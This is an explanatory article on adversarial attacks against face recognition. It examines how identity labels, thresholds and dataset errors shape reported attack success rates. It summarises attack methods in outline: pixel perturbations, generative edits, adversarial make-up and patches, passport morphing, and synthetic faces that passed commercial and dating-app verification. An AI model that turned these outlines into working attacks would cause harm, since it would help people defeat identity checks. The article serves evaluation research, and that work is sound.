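# Ground truth and labelling oracles in the evaluation of adversarial attacks on face recognition

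## How face recognition systems decide, and what it means to attack one

Face recognition software identifies the person in an image or determines whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check passports, and police use it to search photo collections. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a face image, or to the face itself, that causes the software to give a wrong answer about identity. Some researchers build attacks to find out how far a system can be trusted, while others want to help people keep their own photographs out of face searches.

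An evaluator needs both the system's answer, which is easy to read off, and the correct answer to tell whether an attack worked. The correct answer is harder to determine because the attack has altered the image, and the face may no longer clearly show the original person.

### From an image to an answer

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps a photograph goes through before any comparison takes place. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. The software crops the image to the box, aligns the face so that its features sit in a standard position, and resizes the crop to the dimensions the recognition network takes as input, often 112 by 112 pixels. The network then computes an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. It is trained to place embeddings of the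 same person close together and those of different people far apart. The steps before the embedding also affect accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reports that alignment alone raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely used network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

To compare two embeddings a and b, most systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

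cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their Euclidean lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1. If it reaches a fixed threshold, the system declares that the two images show the same person.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A person's enrolled image, the one the system holds on file, has the embedding (3, 4), and a new photograph of the same person has the embedding (4, 3). The score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger's photograph has the embedding (12, −5), so its score is (36 − 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.246. With a threshold of 0.271, the system accepts the new photograph of the enrolled person and rejects the stranger's.

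Some papers use a distance instead of a similarity, so small values mean "same". The choice doesn't affect the decisions. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an early benchmark of attacks on face recognition, notes that for embeddings of length one the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). Its squared distance limit of 1.432 for ArcFace, another standard network, is therefore equivalent to a cosine threshold of 0.284.

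### Errors, and where the threshold comes from

Systems use these scores for two tasks. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a traveller matches a passport photo. Identification is one-to-many, where the system searches a gallery of enrolled people for a match to one image. Most attack papers evaluate verification, which has the simpler test protocol.

A verification system can wrongly accept a non-mated pair (images of two different people) or wrongly reject a mated pair (two images of the same person). The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs it accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs it rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a benchmark report from the US standards agency, gives both as functions of the threshold T, written FMR(T) and FNMR(T). Raising T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

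The usual way to pick T is to choose a tolerable false match rate, score many non-mated pairs, and take the score that only that share of them reaches. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, did this with 500 photographs, which make 124,750 pairs. For a false match rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that about 1,250 of those pairs reach. For a network called IRSE50, that score was 0.271, the value in the example above. Even this step needs identity labels to establish that the pairs are non-mated. The 500 photographs came from a collection without labels, so Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the procedure on a second collection, using one photograph per labelled person.

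A threshold set this way is valid only for the kind of input used to set it. Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed thirteen attack methods from 2021 to 2026 and found that ten were evaluated with the same four thresholds, copied from paper to paper, with a nominal false match rate of 1%. The actual rate is close to that on aligned crops. But many of these papers gave the network the whole photograph, where shared backgrounds and framing raise the scores between different people, and the true rate was between 2.3% and 5.4%. The copied threshold for IRSE50 is 0.241, so the system would accept the stranger in the example, who scored 0.246.

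Operational systems use false match rates far below 1%. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST's current one-to-one test uses a default rate of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 still rejected only 1.08% of mated pairs in a border-crossing category. A stricter rate noticeably lowers the maximum distance allowed for a match. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) lists a maximum distance for ArcFace of 0.69 at one false match in 10,000 and 0.62 at one in 100,000.

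For identification, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), on one-to-many search, treats the false positive rate as a function of both T and the number of people enrolled in the gallery. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, a search through 100 strangers would produce at least one false match with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance were one in a million, the gallery would need about a million people to reach the same probability.

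### Dodging and impersonation

In a dodging attack, the attacker starts from a mated pair and tries to push the score below the threshold, so that the system no longer matches a person to their own enrolled image. In an impersonation attack, the attacker starts from a non-mated pair and tries to push the score to or above the threshold, so that the system mistakes the attacker for a chosen target. In the example, the dodger has to lower the score from 0.96 to below 0.271, while the impersonator has to raise it from 0.246 by only 0.025. "Obfuscation" and "evasion" often mean dodging, though some authors call any attack at test time an evasion.

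*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) defines a successful attack by the image's appearance as well as its score. In both impersonation and dodging, the altered image must still look much like the attacker. Without this requirement, submitting a photograph of somebody else would count as a successful attack.

A stricter threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, so an impersonation rate measured at a 1% false match rate is probably a poor guide to the rate at a border gate with a false match rate of one in a million.

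Whether dodging or impersonation is easier depends on the set-up. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the attackers had no access to the competing systems. One attack method fooled the winning entry in 40.6% of dodging attempts and 19.8% of impersonation attempts, and dodging succeeded more often than impersonation against three of the four entries overall. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network and measured the smallest change needed for each attack to succeed. For fourteen of fifteen networks, impersonation needed a slightly smaller change than dodging.

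### Three ways of making an attack

The oldest approach changes pixel values by amounts too small to notice. The attacker limits the size of the change, measured by some norm, to a budget ε. Under the most common one, the maximum norm, ε = 8 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. The attacker then computes the gradient, which describes how the similarity score responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel in the direction that helps the attack, usually over many small steps, clipping the total change to the budget after each. This is a white-box attack, which requires access to the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they work on a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack made against one model to fool another. Success depends heavily on the budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a standard transfer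 attack at 3.2% dodging success with ε = 8 and 96.3% with ε = 32. Success also depends on the processing before recognition. When Croft and colleagues gave the attacker and the system different face detectors but left the recognition network unchanged, the success of one attack fell from 100% to 22% in the worst combination.

Generative edits drop the pixel limit and change the face's apparent age, pose, lighting, expression or make-up. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds the internal code from which an image generator, StyleGAN3, reproduces a given photograph, then shifts that code step by step to lower the similarity with the person's enrolled image, keeping the total shift within a budget β. The resulting edits correspond to ageing, pose and illumination. Across seven networks that got about 99% of unaltered mated pairs right on a standard test set, the largest budget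 cut the average to about 46%. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) aims at impersonation with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. For each pair of faces, it trains a small add-on to the model until the output scores as the target on substitute networks. The paper reports an average success rate of 84.86%. *STYLEAT* also reports that noise filters and similar clean-up steps undid much of DiffPrivate, an earlier diffusion attack, but hardly affected its own edits. This suggests that DiffPrivate, though a generative attack, owed part of its success to invisible pixel noise rather than to the visible edit.

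Attackers can also wear the alteration on their faces. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames in 2016 that covered about 6.5% of the face image. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) reports that a camera system recognised people in 47.57% of video frames without make-up and 1.22% with adversarial make-up. Random make-up lowered the figure to 33.73%, so tests of worn attacks need a comparison with similar but non-adversarial changes. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed ten people with a printed patch on the forehead, and ArcFace misidentified between 63% and 72% of the frames. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted optimised stripes and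 chevrons on 20 volunteers. Their best pattern cut mean accuracy over ten networks to 0.262 when an image generator applied it, but only from 0.995 to 0.802 on real skin. Even so, several volunteers could not unlock their phones, which the paper attributes to the strict thresholds that phones probably use.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues define it over N test pairs as

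ASR = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[ C(xᵢ′, rᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

xᵢ′ is the attacked image, and rᵢ is the reference image the system compares it with. C is the system's answer, 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people", and yᵢ is the correct answer. 𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a dodging test every yᵢ is 1, so the rate is the share of pairs that score below the threshold, which is how Kaznacheev and colleagues define it. In an impersonation test every yᵢ is 0, so the rate is the share that score above the threshold, the form Ahmadieh and Karimian use.

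Robust accuracy is the share of pairs that the system still classifies correctly under attack, so on the same pairs it and the attack success rate add up to 100%. Shapira and colleagues alter one image of each mated pair and report the share that the system still accepts, with the threshold set for a 1% false match rate on unaltered images. One of their networks, a ResNet, kept 39.5% robust accuracy at the largest budget, which is an attack success rate of 60.5%. Up to 0.9 percentage points of that success rate come from pairs the network had already wrongly rejected before the attack.

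Figures from different papers are hard to compare because their conventions differ. Some papers compare the attacked photograph with the original, others with a different picture of the person. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a dodge as successful when the detector finds no face at all. The choice of threshold can also account for much of the result. When they reran AMT-GAN, a make-up attack from 2022, and replaced the copied thresholds with ones that fitted the input, its impersonation success dropped from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same images. Tremoço and colleagues add a measure that does not depend on a single chosen threshold, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. For the winning entry, it rose from 4.11% on clean images to 25.93% under attack.

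Yang and colleagues take yᵢ from the original pair, before the attack, rather than computing it, and carry it over to the altered image. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) includes the same step in its definition of robustness, under which a system is robust on a pair if no permitted change moves its answer away from y, the label of the unaltered pair. Hardly anyone would object to keeping the label after a shift of 8 levels in 255, but a generative edit can change whom the face appears to show. If an impersonation edit reshapes a face until every onlooker would take it for the target, and the system answers "same person", that counts as a success for the attacker under the formula, even though the onlookers would say that the system was right.

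The checks usually reported with these figures do not settle this question. Ahmadieh and Karimian assess their images with three standard measures of realism and closeness to the source image, none of which directly measures whose face a person would see. Shapira and colleagues cap β to preserve identity, yet they report that people's accuracy at matching the faces dropped substantially at the largest budget, which was used for the 46% figure above. Both the attack success rate and robust accuracy need a correct label for an image created after the dataset was labelled. That label could come from the record of who stood before the camera, from people who look at the altered face, or from a second model used in their place. These sources can disagree, so an evaluator has to decide where the label comes from before either number is meaningful.

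## What makes an identity label true

An identity label names a particular person, so appearance alone does not make it true. The same person can look different after forty years or an operation on the jaw, and two different people can look alike. A label such as "cat", by contrast, is correct because of what the picture shows. If someone edits a photograph of a cat until everybody sees a dog, "dog" becomes the better label.

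An image of a face can have two identities. Its recorded identity is the person who was in front of the camera, as known from how the image was made. Its perceived identity is the person observers think it shows. The two agree for most ordinary photographs, but they can differ when the face provides too little information or misleading information.

Software can also fail to match two photographs that are correctly labelled as the same person. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 produced scores that fewer than one in two million non-mated pairs reach. One from 2014 failed to match the photographs, producing a score that 48% of non-mated pairs reach.

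### Disguises

A disguise can change only the perceived identity. If a man wears a silicone mask of his neighbour and a system accepts him as the neighbour, the system is wrong according to the record, even if every onlooker would have made the same mistake. The system is also wrong if it fails to match him to his passport when he wears a balaclava, although nobody could have recognised him.

Whether these errors matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A border agency wants to know whether the wrong person can get through, so it needs the recorded identity. A researcher arguing that a network misidentifies faces people recognize easily also needs the perceived identity. Without it, the balaclava would count as evidence of a flaw in the network.

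The identity labels in *Adversarial Camouflage* rest on a record of who was photographed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed 20 volunteers in five poses and at two distances, with a bare face, a random painted pattern and two optimised patterns. Volunteers who normally wear glasses posed with and without them. The researchers took all 1,120 photographs themselves, so they knew who was in each one, and they photographed each person on a single day, so ageing played no part. Mean accuracy fell from 0.995 to 0.802 under the best pattern, and there is no reason to dispute the labels used to measure that fall. The random pattern lowered accuracy only to 0.949, so about three quarters of the fall came from the optimisation rather than the presence of paint.

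The paper calls this part of the work "Human Evaluation", but the 20 participants only wore the face paint, and nobody judged whether pairs of painted faces matched. The accuracy figures don't depend on such judgements, but a claim that people would still recognise the wearers would.

### Inheriting the label of the source image

In a digital attack, nobody stands before a camera with the altered face. Carrying the source image's label over to the edited image, as Yang and colleagues do, is known here as label inheritance. If x is the source image, r the reference image and x′ the edited version, the evaluator sets

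y(x′, r) = y(x, r)

for every x′ within the edit budget. This assumes identity preservation, the condition that the edited face still shows the original person according to the labelling oracle, which is whatever process the evaluation treats as giving the correct label.

Label inheritance must fail for large enough changes. Suppose an image generator has an internal code for Anna's face and another for Ben's, and an editor moves from Anna's code to Ben's in a hundred small steps. Under label inheritance, every image along the way is labelled Anna, including the last one, which is the generator's picture of Ben. An editor who started from Ben's code would label the same picture Ben. That picture and Ben's passport photograph would be a non-mated pair for the first editor and a mated pair for the second.

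The inherited label must therefore become false somewhere between the two codes, and an edit budget is meant to stop the edit before that point. But the size of the budget alone doesn't show how much of the person's identity is left, and a budget that preserves identity for one face may be too large for another.

A generative edit that widens the jaw and moves the cheekbones in a photo of Anna leaves her face as it was and produces a picture of a face she doesn't have. A defender of label inheritance could compare the edit to surgery, which can make the same changes without making the patient a different person. But the patient is a living person whose history connects the old face to the new one, and no such history connects Anna to the face in the edited picture.

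A better defence is that the inherited label is reasonable if the edited image could have been a photograph of the source person. Changes of lighting, pose or plausible ageing easily meet this condition, but a new bone structure in an adult generally doesn't. After such a change, the fact that the edit began with a photograph of Anna no longer establishes whose face the result shows.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues relied on inherited labels in the simulated part of their study, in which GPT-5.2 added patterns to 92 images of 32 people. The generator redraws the whole picture, so it could also have changed the face. To check, they first had it redraw photographs without adding a pattern. The results were not identical to the originals, but ten recognition networks classified between 98.3% and 100% of the comparisons correctly, about as well as on unaltered photographs.

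This is good evidence that the generator can redraw a face without changing the person's identity, but weaker evidence about the attacked images, because the control images had no pattern and the generator may behave differently when it has to paint one. The experiment also confirmed the identities with the same networks whose errors it later counted. For the painted images, the paper adds only an opinion that a human would recognise the person in an example. The best pattern cut accuracy far more in simulation than on skin, and some of that gap could come from changes of identity that the inherited labels do not reflect. Another possible explanation is that the real photographs were taken in consistent light on a single day, which makes matching easier.

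### Morphs and faces of nobody

A morph blends photographs of two people into one image that resembles both. Because its source photographs show two people, label inheritance gives it two identity labels. Observers may also accept it as either person.

Grother describes how a morphed photograph can be used to attack passport control. Some countries let applicants submit their own photographs. An accomplice applies with a morph of their own face and the attacker's, the passport office sees a good likeness of the applicant, and the attacker travels on the passport. When the gate matches the attacker's live face to the passport photograph, the two images do not clearly show an error, because the attacker's face is part of the photograph. The gate should still reject the attacker because the passport belongs to the accomplice, and ownership cannot be determined from the images alone.

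NIST evaluates morph detection separately from face matching, as the task of detecting whether one image blends two people's faces. Attack evaluations should probably do the same, because neither "same person" nor "different people" is a good label for a morph paired with one of its contributors.

A synthetic face presents the opposite problem because it depicts no real person. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) made faces that look unlike a chosen target but that a recognition system accepts as the target. They tested these faces on CompareFaces, a commercial Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that returns a confidence score for two faces.

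The attack starts from a set of faces that share an attribute, such as appearing male. The attacker computes the 100 main directions in which the faces' embeddings vary and generates one face for each. The attacker submits a photograph of the target, say a woman, for comparison with these 100 faces, and uses the scores to calculate how much of each direction to mix in to get as close as possible to the target's embedding while staying in the "male" region. A generator turns the resulting embedding into a face.

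The method works because that region comes surprisingly close to everyone. For a random direction in a space of d dimensions and its projection onto a subspace of k dimensions, Kim and colleagues show that the expected squared cosine similarity is

E[cos²] = k / d

With k = 100 and embeddings of 512 numbers, the typical similarity is about √(100/512) = 0.44, which is above 0.342, the highest threshold that the paper says many systems use. If the faces with an attribute fill such a subspace, which the paper supports by experiment but doesn't prove, there will usually be a male face that the system matches to any given woman.

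The best success rate on AWS in the main experiment was over 93%, at the default threshold of 0.8 and with one query of 100 face images per target. The weakest combination of generator, dataset and attribute reached 66.6%. At 0.99, the threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the best result in the same experiment was 13.7%. The query count excludes the scores between the 100 faces themselves, which the attacker also needs and which take up to 10,000 comparisons. These scores don't depend on the target, so the attacker can collect them once and reuse them.

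We can call these acceptances errors only if we decide that the face is not the target's. Label inheritance would give the wrong result, because the target is the only particular person whose photograph the attacker submits. The generated face would therefore inherit the target's identity, and AWS would be right to accept it. Kim and colleagues rely on appearance instead, and count a face as a success only if the system accepts it as the target and it has the chosen attribute, which the target lacks.

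For the AWS tests, AWS's own classifier provided the attribute check. A face that looks male is reasonable evidence that the picture isn't of a particular woman, but the classifier measures apparent gender, not identity. A more direct label would have to come from people comparing the two faces, for instance by panel consensus.

In a further test, the researchers generated profile pictures from their own selfies and used them on dating apps, including Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The accounts passed live face verification and received verified badges, even though the profile face differed from the user in attributes such as gender. The label is easier to defend here because a badge is supposed to mean that the profile shows the account holder, and these pictures were not photographs of anyone.

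### Identical twins

The record clearly distinguishes identical twins, but observers may be unable to tell them apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of one in 10,000 among people of the same sex in the general population. At these thresholds, five of the most accurate algorithms accepted between 99.5% and 99.6% of identical twin pairs as the same person. They also accepted between 78% and 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs and between 3% and 16% of different-sex pairs.

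Each of those acceptances is an error according to the record. An impersonation attack by an identical twin would almost always succeed without altering the image, so a success rate that included pairs of twins would partly measure family resemblance.

Low image resolution may explain part of the difficulty. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a patented algorithm from 2004 that could separate twins by their skin texture. About 120 pixels between the eyes was considered enough for it, but the median in their immigration images was 42. Many recognition networks also shrink the face image before processing it, which removes fine detail. A pair that nobody can tell apart in a small crop might be distinguishable in a sharper photograph, so perceived identity depends on which version of the image observers see.

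The twins data also had errors in its records. Some files listed person A as the twin of B but B as the twin of C. Some participants received a new identifier when they came back in another year, so two images of the same person appeared as a non-mated pair. When algorithms correctly matched these images, the results looked like false matches.

### Errors in the record

Mistakes like these occur in most large face datasets and take two forms, which affect different error rates. If one person has two labels, some mated pairs enter the test as non-mated and raise the apparent false match rate. If two people share a label, some non-mated pairs enter as mated and raise the apparent false non-match rate. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports both forms across two widely used datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CelebA. Some people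 had two labels because their names were spelled in different ways.

The standard LFW test has 6,000 pairs, half of them mated. Hasnat, Bohné and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepVisage* that their network scored 99.62% on it, with 23 errors. They found that three of those errors were pairs labelled as mated that showed different people. The network had been right about all three. Counting them as correct raised its accuracy only to 99.67%, but removed 13% of the errors.

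Correcting wrong labels can change how two systems rank. *DeepID3* (2015) noted that the LFW website had announced three wrongly labelled pairs. The DeepID3 network had scored 99.53% and its predecessor, DeepID2+, 99.47%, a lead of about four pairs. With the three labels corrected, both scored 99.52%, so DeepID3's lead had come from agreeing with the wrong labels more often.

The errata on the home page of *Labeled Faces in the Wild* list six wrongly labelled mated pairs. The maintainers left them in place and ask researchers not to correct them, so that new results can be compared with old ones. As a result, a system that judged every pair correctly would score 99.9% rather than 100%.

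Better-funded tests have needed corrections too. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that measured false non-match rates fell substantially when NIST replaced its mugshot collection with one whose identity labels were much more reliable. NIST also corrected some labels in its set of unconstrained photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) lists other images that NIST removed from its search test, such as tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the intended person. Miss rates then fell for every algorithm, although, as in the first case, the algorithms hadn't changed.

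Datasets gathered from the web have weaker records of identity. Their makers typically collect images with search engines and automatic procedures, so a label may reflect the name attached to a picture online rather than knowledge of who was photographed. Varkarakis and Corcoran (2020), in *Dataset Cleaning*, looked for errors in CelebA, which has 202,599 images under 10,177 identities. They used a recognition network to find the 3% of identities whose images were least alike, then examined suspicious images by eye. Of the 310 identities flagged, 301 contained mislabelled images. The cleaned dataset had 5,122 fewer images.

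Because that method relies on a network to find labelling mistakes, it may miss cases where two similar-looking people share a label. Recognition systems are most likely to fail on such pairs, so labels cleaned this way may be least reliable on the hardest pairs.

Human checking has limits as well. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looked for people in IJB-C, a common test set, who also appear in WebFace42M, a large training set. A network flagged likely matches by similarity, and human reviewers examined a sample of 90. They could judge only 49 and confirmed about two thirds of those. Most of the cases they couldn't judge were among the less similar matches. When the identity record is missing or doubtful, the evaluator has to rely on perceived identity, which reviewers may be unable to determine.

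### How label errors limit a low false match rate

A few wrong labels do little harm at a false match rate of 1%, but at one in a million they can dominate the measurement. Let ε be the share of supposedly non-mated pairs that really show one person. The system accepts the true non-mated pairs at its real false match rate, and it accepts the mislabelled ones about as often as it accepts any mated pair. The measured rate is therefore

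FMR_measured = (1 − ε) · FMR + ε · (1 − FNMR)

An accurate system has an FNMR close to zero, so the measured rate is roughly FMR + ε. Suppose the true FMR is one in a million and one pair in 100,000 is mislabelled. The measured rate is then about 11 in a million, and ten of every eleven apparent false matches are correct matches.

Very few duplicated people can produce such an error. A test with M identity labels and one image per label has M(M − 1)/2 pairs labelled as non-mated. If one person appears under two labels, one of those pairs is mislabelled. The table gives the resulting floor, the lowest false match rate the test can show if the system recognises the duplicated people.

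| Identity labels | Non-mated pairs | Floor with one duplicate | Floor if 1% of labels are duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2 in 1 million | 2 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 10 million |

With 1,000 labels, a single duplicate makes it impossible to measure a rate of one in a million properly. The 1% threshold that Parlayıcı and colleagues set using 500 unlabelled photographs is much less sensitive to duplicates, because even ten unnoticed ones would make up less than 1% of the pairs above it.

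A larger dataset lowers the minimum false match rate that can be measured in one-to-one comparisons, but it doesn't help in the same way with searches. Grother and colleagues (2021) ran 331,201 searches for people who were supposedly absent from a gallery of 12 million. If one in 1,000 of those people were enrolled under another identifier, about 331 searches would return a correct match that counted as false. However large the gallery, the measured false positive rate could not fall below one in 1,000 unless the system missed some of those matches.

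The NIST results are consistent with this. The two most accurate algorithms had fairly steady miss rates until the threshold was strict enough to allow false positives in only about one search in 400, after which miss rates rose quickly. By NIST's calculation, that threshold produced 828 false positives in almost four trillion comparisons, or one in five billion. Grother and colleagues attribute the rise to lookalikes, twins and, at the extreme, people present under more than one identifier, along with low scores from poor images and ageing. Grother's 2026 slides still list identity label errors among the causes of high non-mate scores. Correctly labelled twins have the same numerical effect as duplicates, so cleaning the records would not remove the whole problem.

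If a share δ of the pairs labelled as mated show different people, an otherwise perfect system will appear to have a false non-match rate of about δ. The six mislabelled pairs in LFW are 0.2% of its 3,000 mated pairs. The best algorithms in the twins report had a false non-match rate of 0.21% on mugshots, so a 0.2% label error would be about as large as the rate being measured.

Label errors of this size add little directly to an attack success rate. If 0.2% of the pairs in a dodging test were never mated, they add at most 0.2 percentage points to a result that may be 60%. They can distort the result much more by raising the threshold. Suppose an evaluator wants a false match rate of one in a million and has 1,000 labels, two of which belong to the same person. The evaluator must set the threshold above the score of that pair. If the pair is a typical mated pair, the system will then reject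 about half of all mated pairs even without an attack. The duplicate label will therefore make dodging look easy and impersonation look hard.

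## The labelling oracle in the definition of an adversarial example

The label errors above exist before anyone attacks the system, but an attack adds a new image that nobody has labelled. To handle this, some formal definitions of an adversarial example include the labelling oracle as a function, while others omit it and limit how much the attack can change the original image.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, found that most definitions of the time had no oracle. Given an input x, the attacker looked for an x′ such that

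f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′) and Δ(x, x′) < ε

Here f₁ is the classifier under attack, Δ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. Neither condition refers to the correct label, so both would hold even if a small edit turned an image of a cat into one of a dog and the classifier correctly changed its answer.

### The classifier f₁ and the oracle f₂

Wang and colleagues add a second function, f₂, for the oracle. Like f₁, it takes an input from a set X and returns a label from a set Y. For photographs of objects, f₂ is usually a group of human annotators, but it can also be a machine. In one example, attackers alter malicious PDF files until a learned detector classifies them as harmless. The oracle is a virtual machine that opens each file and checks whether it still does harm.

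The oracle works in two steps. A function g₂ extracts the features that matter for the task, and a simpler function c₂ turns those features into a label, so f₂(x) = c₂(g₂(x)). A distance d₂ measures how far apart two inputs are in these features. Someone reading a handwritten digit ignores stray marks in the background, so such marks add nothing to d₂, however many pixels they cover. An adversarial example x′ of x then meets three conditions:

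- f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), so the classifier changes its answer.
- d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂, so the two inputs differ by less than a small amount δ₂ in the features the oracle uses.
- f₂(x) = f₂(x′), so the oracle keeps its answer.

Attacks are possible because the classifier and the oracle use different features. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity assumptions, a classifier that uses even one feature the oracle ignores is vulnerable, however accurate it is. An attacker changes that feature until the output of f₁ changes, while d₂ stays near zero. For face networks that receive a whole photograph, the background seems to be such a feature, since a person comparing two faces would ignore it.

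The three conditions don't require the classifier to label x correctly. If it mislabels x but labels x′ correctly, x′ still qualifies as an adversarial example. Later definitions exclude this case by starting only from inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

The assumption that the oracle is noise-free is a harder problem for face recognition. Wang and colleagues include it in their definition of an oracle and leave noisy oracles to future work. Under this assumption, f₂(x′) is a single label. But if seven out of ten observers say that an edited face is still Anna's and three say it isn't, f₂(x′) has no value until somebody decides how to combine their answers. People often make mistakes when comparing the faces of strangers, whereas they rarely disagree about a clearly written digit.

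### A norm in place of the oracle

An attack algorithm may try thousands of candidate images, too many for people to label, so researchers use a norm instead. Wang and colleagues show that this takes two substitutions. The first is to assume that f₂ is continuous almost everywhere, which means that inputs close together in the oracle's features have the same label, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. The condition f₂(x) = f₂(x′) then follows from the condition on d₂. The second is to replace d₂ with a norm on the pixels, which a computer can calculate quickly. This gives the earlier definition, which has no oracle. Its labels are correct only if, as label inheritance assumes, no change smaller than ε alters the oracle's label.

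Pixel norms are a poor substitute for d₂. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can produce a large norm even though people hardly notice it, while removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the norm is small. Shifting a photograph of a face by one pixel might change the values along the border between dark hair and pale skin by 150 levels out of 255, far more than a budget of 8 allows.

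More elaborate measures also fail to match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on the point at which people just notice that two images differ. Pixel norms, structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) and distances between a network's internal representations all failed to match people's judgements. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that whether people notice a difference depends on how much time they are given and how motivated they are to find one, so no fixed ε can mark the limit of what people notice.

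People can notice that a picture has been altered and still give it the same label. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, therefore divide the images within a budget into an oracle-invariant set, where people would keep the original label, and an oracle-sensitive set, where they would not. Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255, the images look unchanged. At 16, some still look unchanged but others don't, including a frog that partly resembles a deer. At 32, many attacks change the label people would give.

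Whether a perturbation changes the true label depends on how the attacker computes it as well as on its size. Attacks computed on a network trained to resist them tend to make the image look like another class, while attacks that use random search can leave the label intact at the same budget. A dodging rate like the 96.3% that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured at ε = 32 therefore needs a check that people still see the same person. Face crops are larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10 images, so the identity may well survive, but the budget isn't enough to confirm this.

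### What is lost without the limit

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the limit and keep the oracle. They write f for the classifier and o for the oracle. Let D be the set of images that the oracle can label, which they take to be all images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

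A = { x ∈ D : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The set A contains every realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, including all the adversarial examples within a norm limit. But an image in A may not be close to any labelled photograph whose label it could take, so somebody has to determine its true label, o(x).

Song and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a requested digit, then searched its latent space for images that the target classifier misclassified. An auxiliary classifier steered the search towards the requested digit, but, as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes, an image it assigns to that digit may still not look real to people. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority answer as the label. Workers could also answer that the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the known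 labels.

They made 1,000 images for each digit against each of two classifiers and kept only images that the classifier misclassified. Using the generator's intended labels, the success rate would have been 100%. Using the crowd workers' labels, it was 86.6% against one classifier and 88.8** against the other. The rate varied widely between digits. People confirmed about 96% of the images meant to show an 8, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of those meant to show a 1, so trusting the generator would have roughly doubled the success rate for that digit.

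Song and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels faces as female or male, and 91.1% of their attacks succeeded. They chose digits and gender because crowd workers find these labels easier and less ambiguous. A worker can say whether a face looks female without knowing whose it is, but needs another photograph for comparison to label its identity.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with a stricter oracle. Attackers may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, but it counts only if the model confidently gives the wrong answer and every human judge agrees that the picture unambiguously shows one of the two. The model may abstain on any attacked image, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary ones, so a defender can't win by abstaining on everything. Defenders may appeal if they disagree with the judges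 about a picture.

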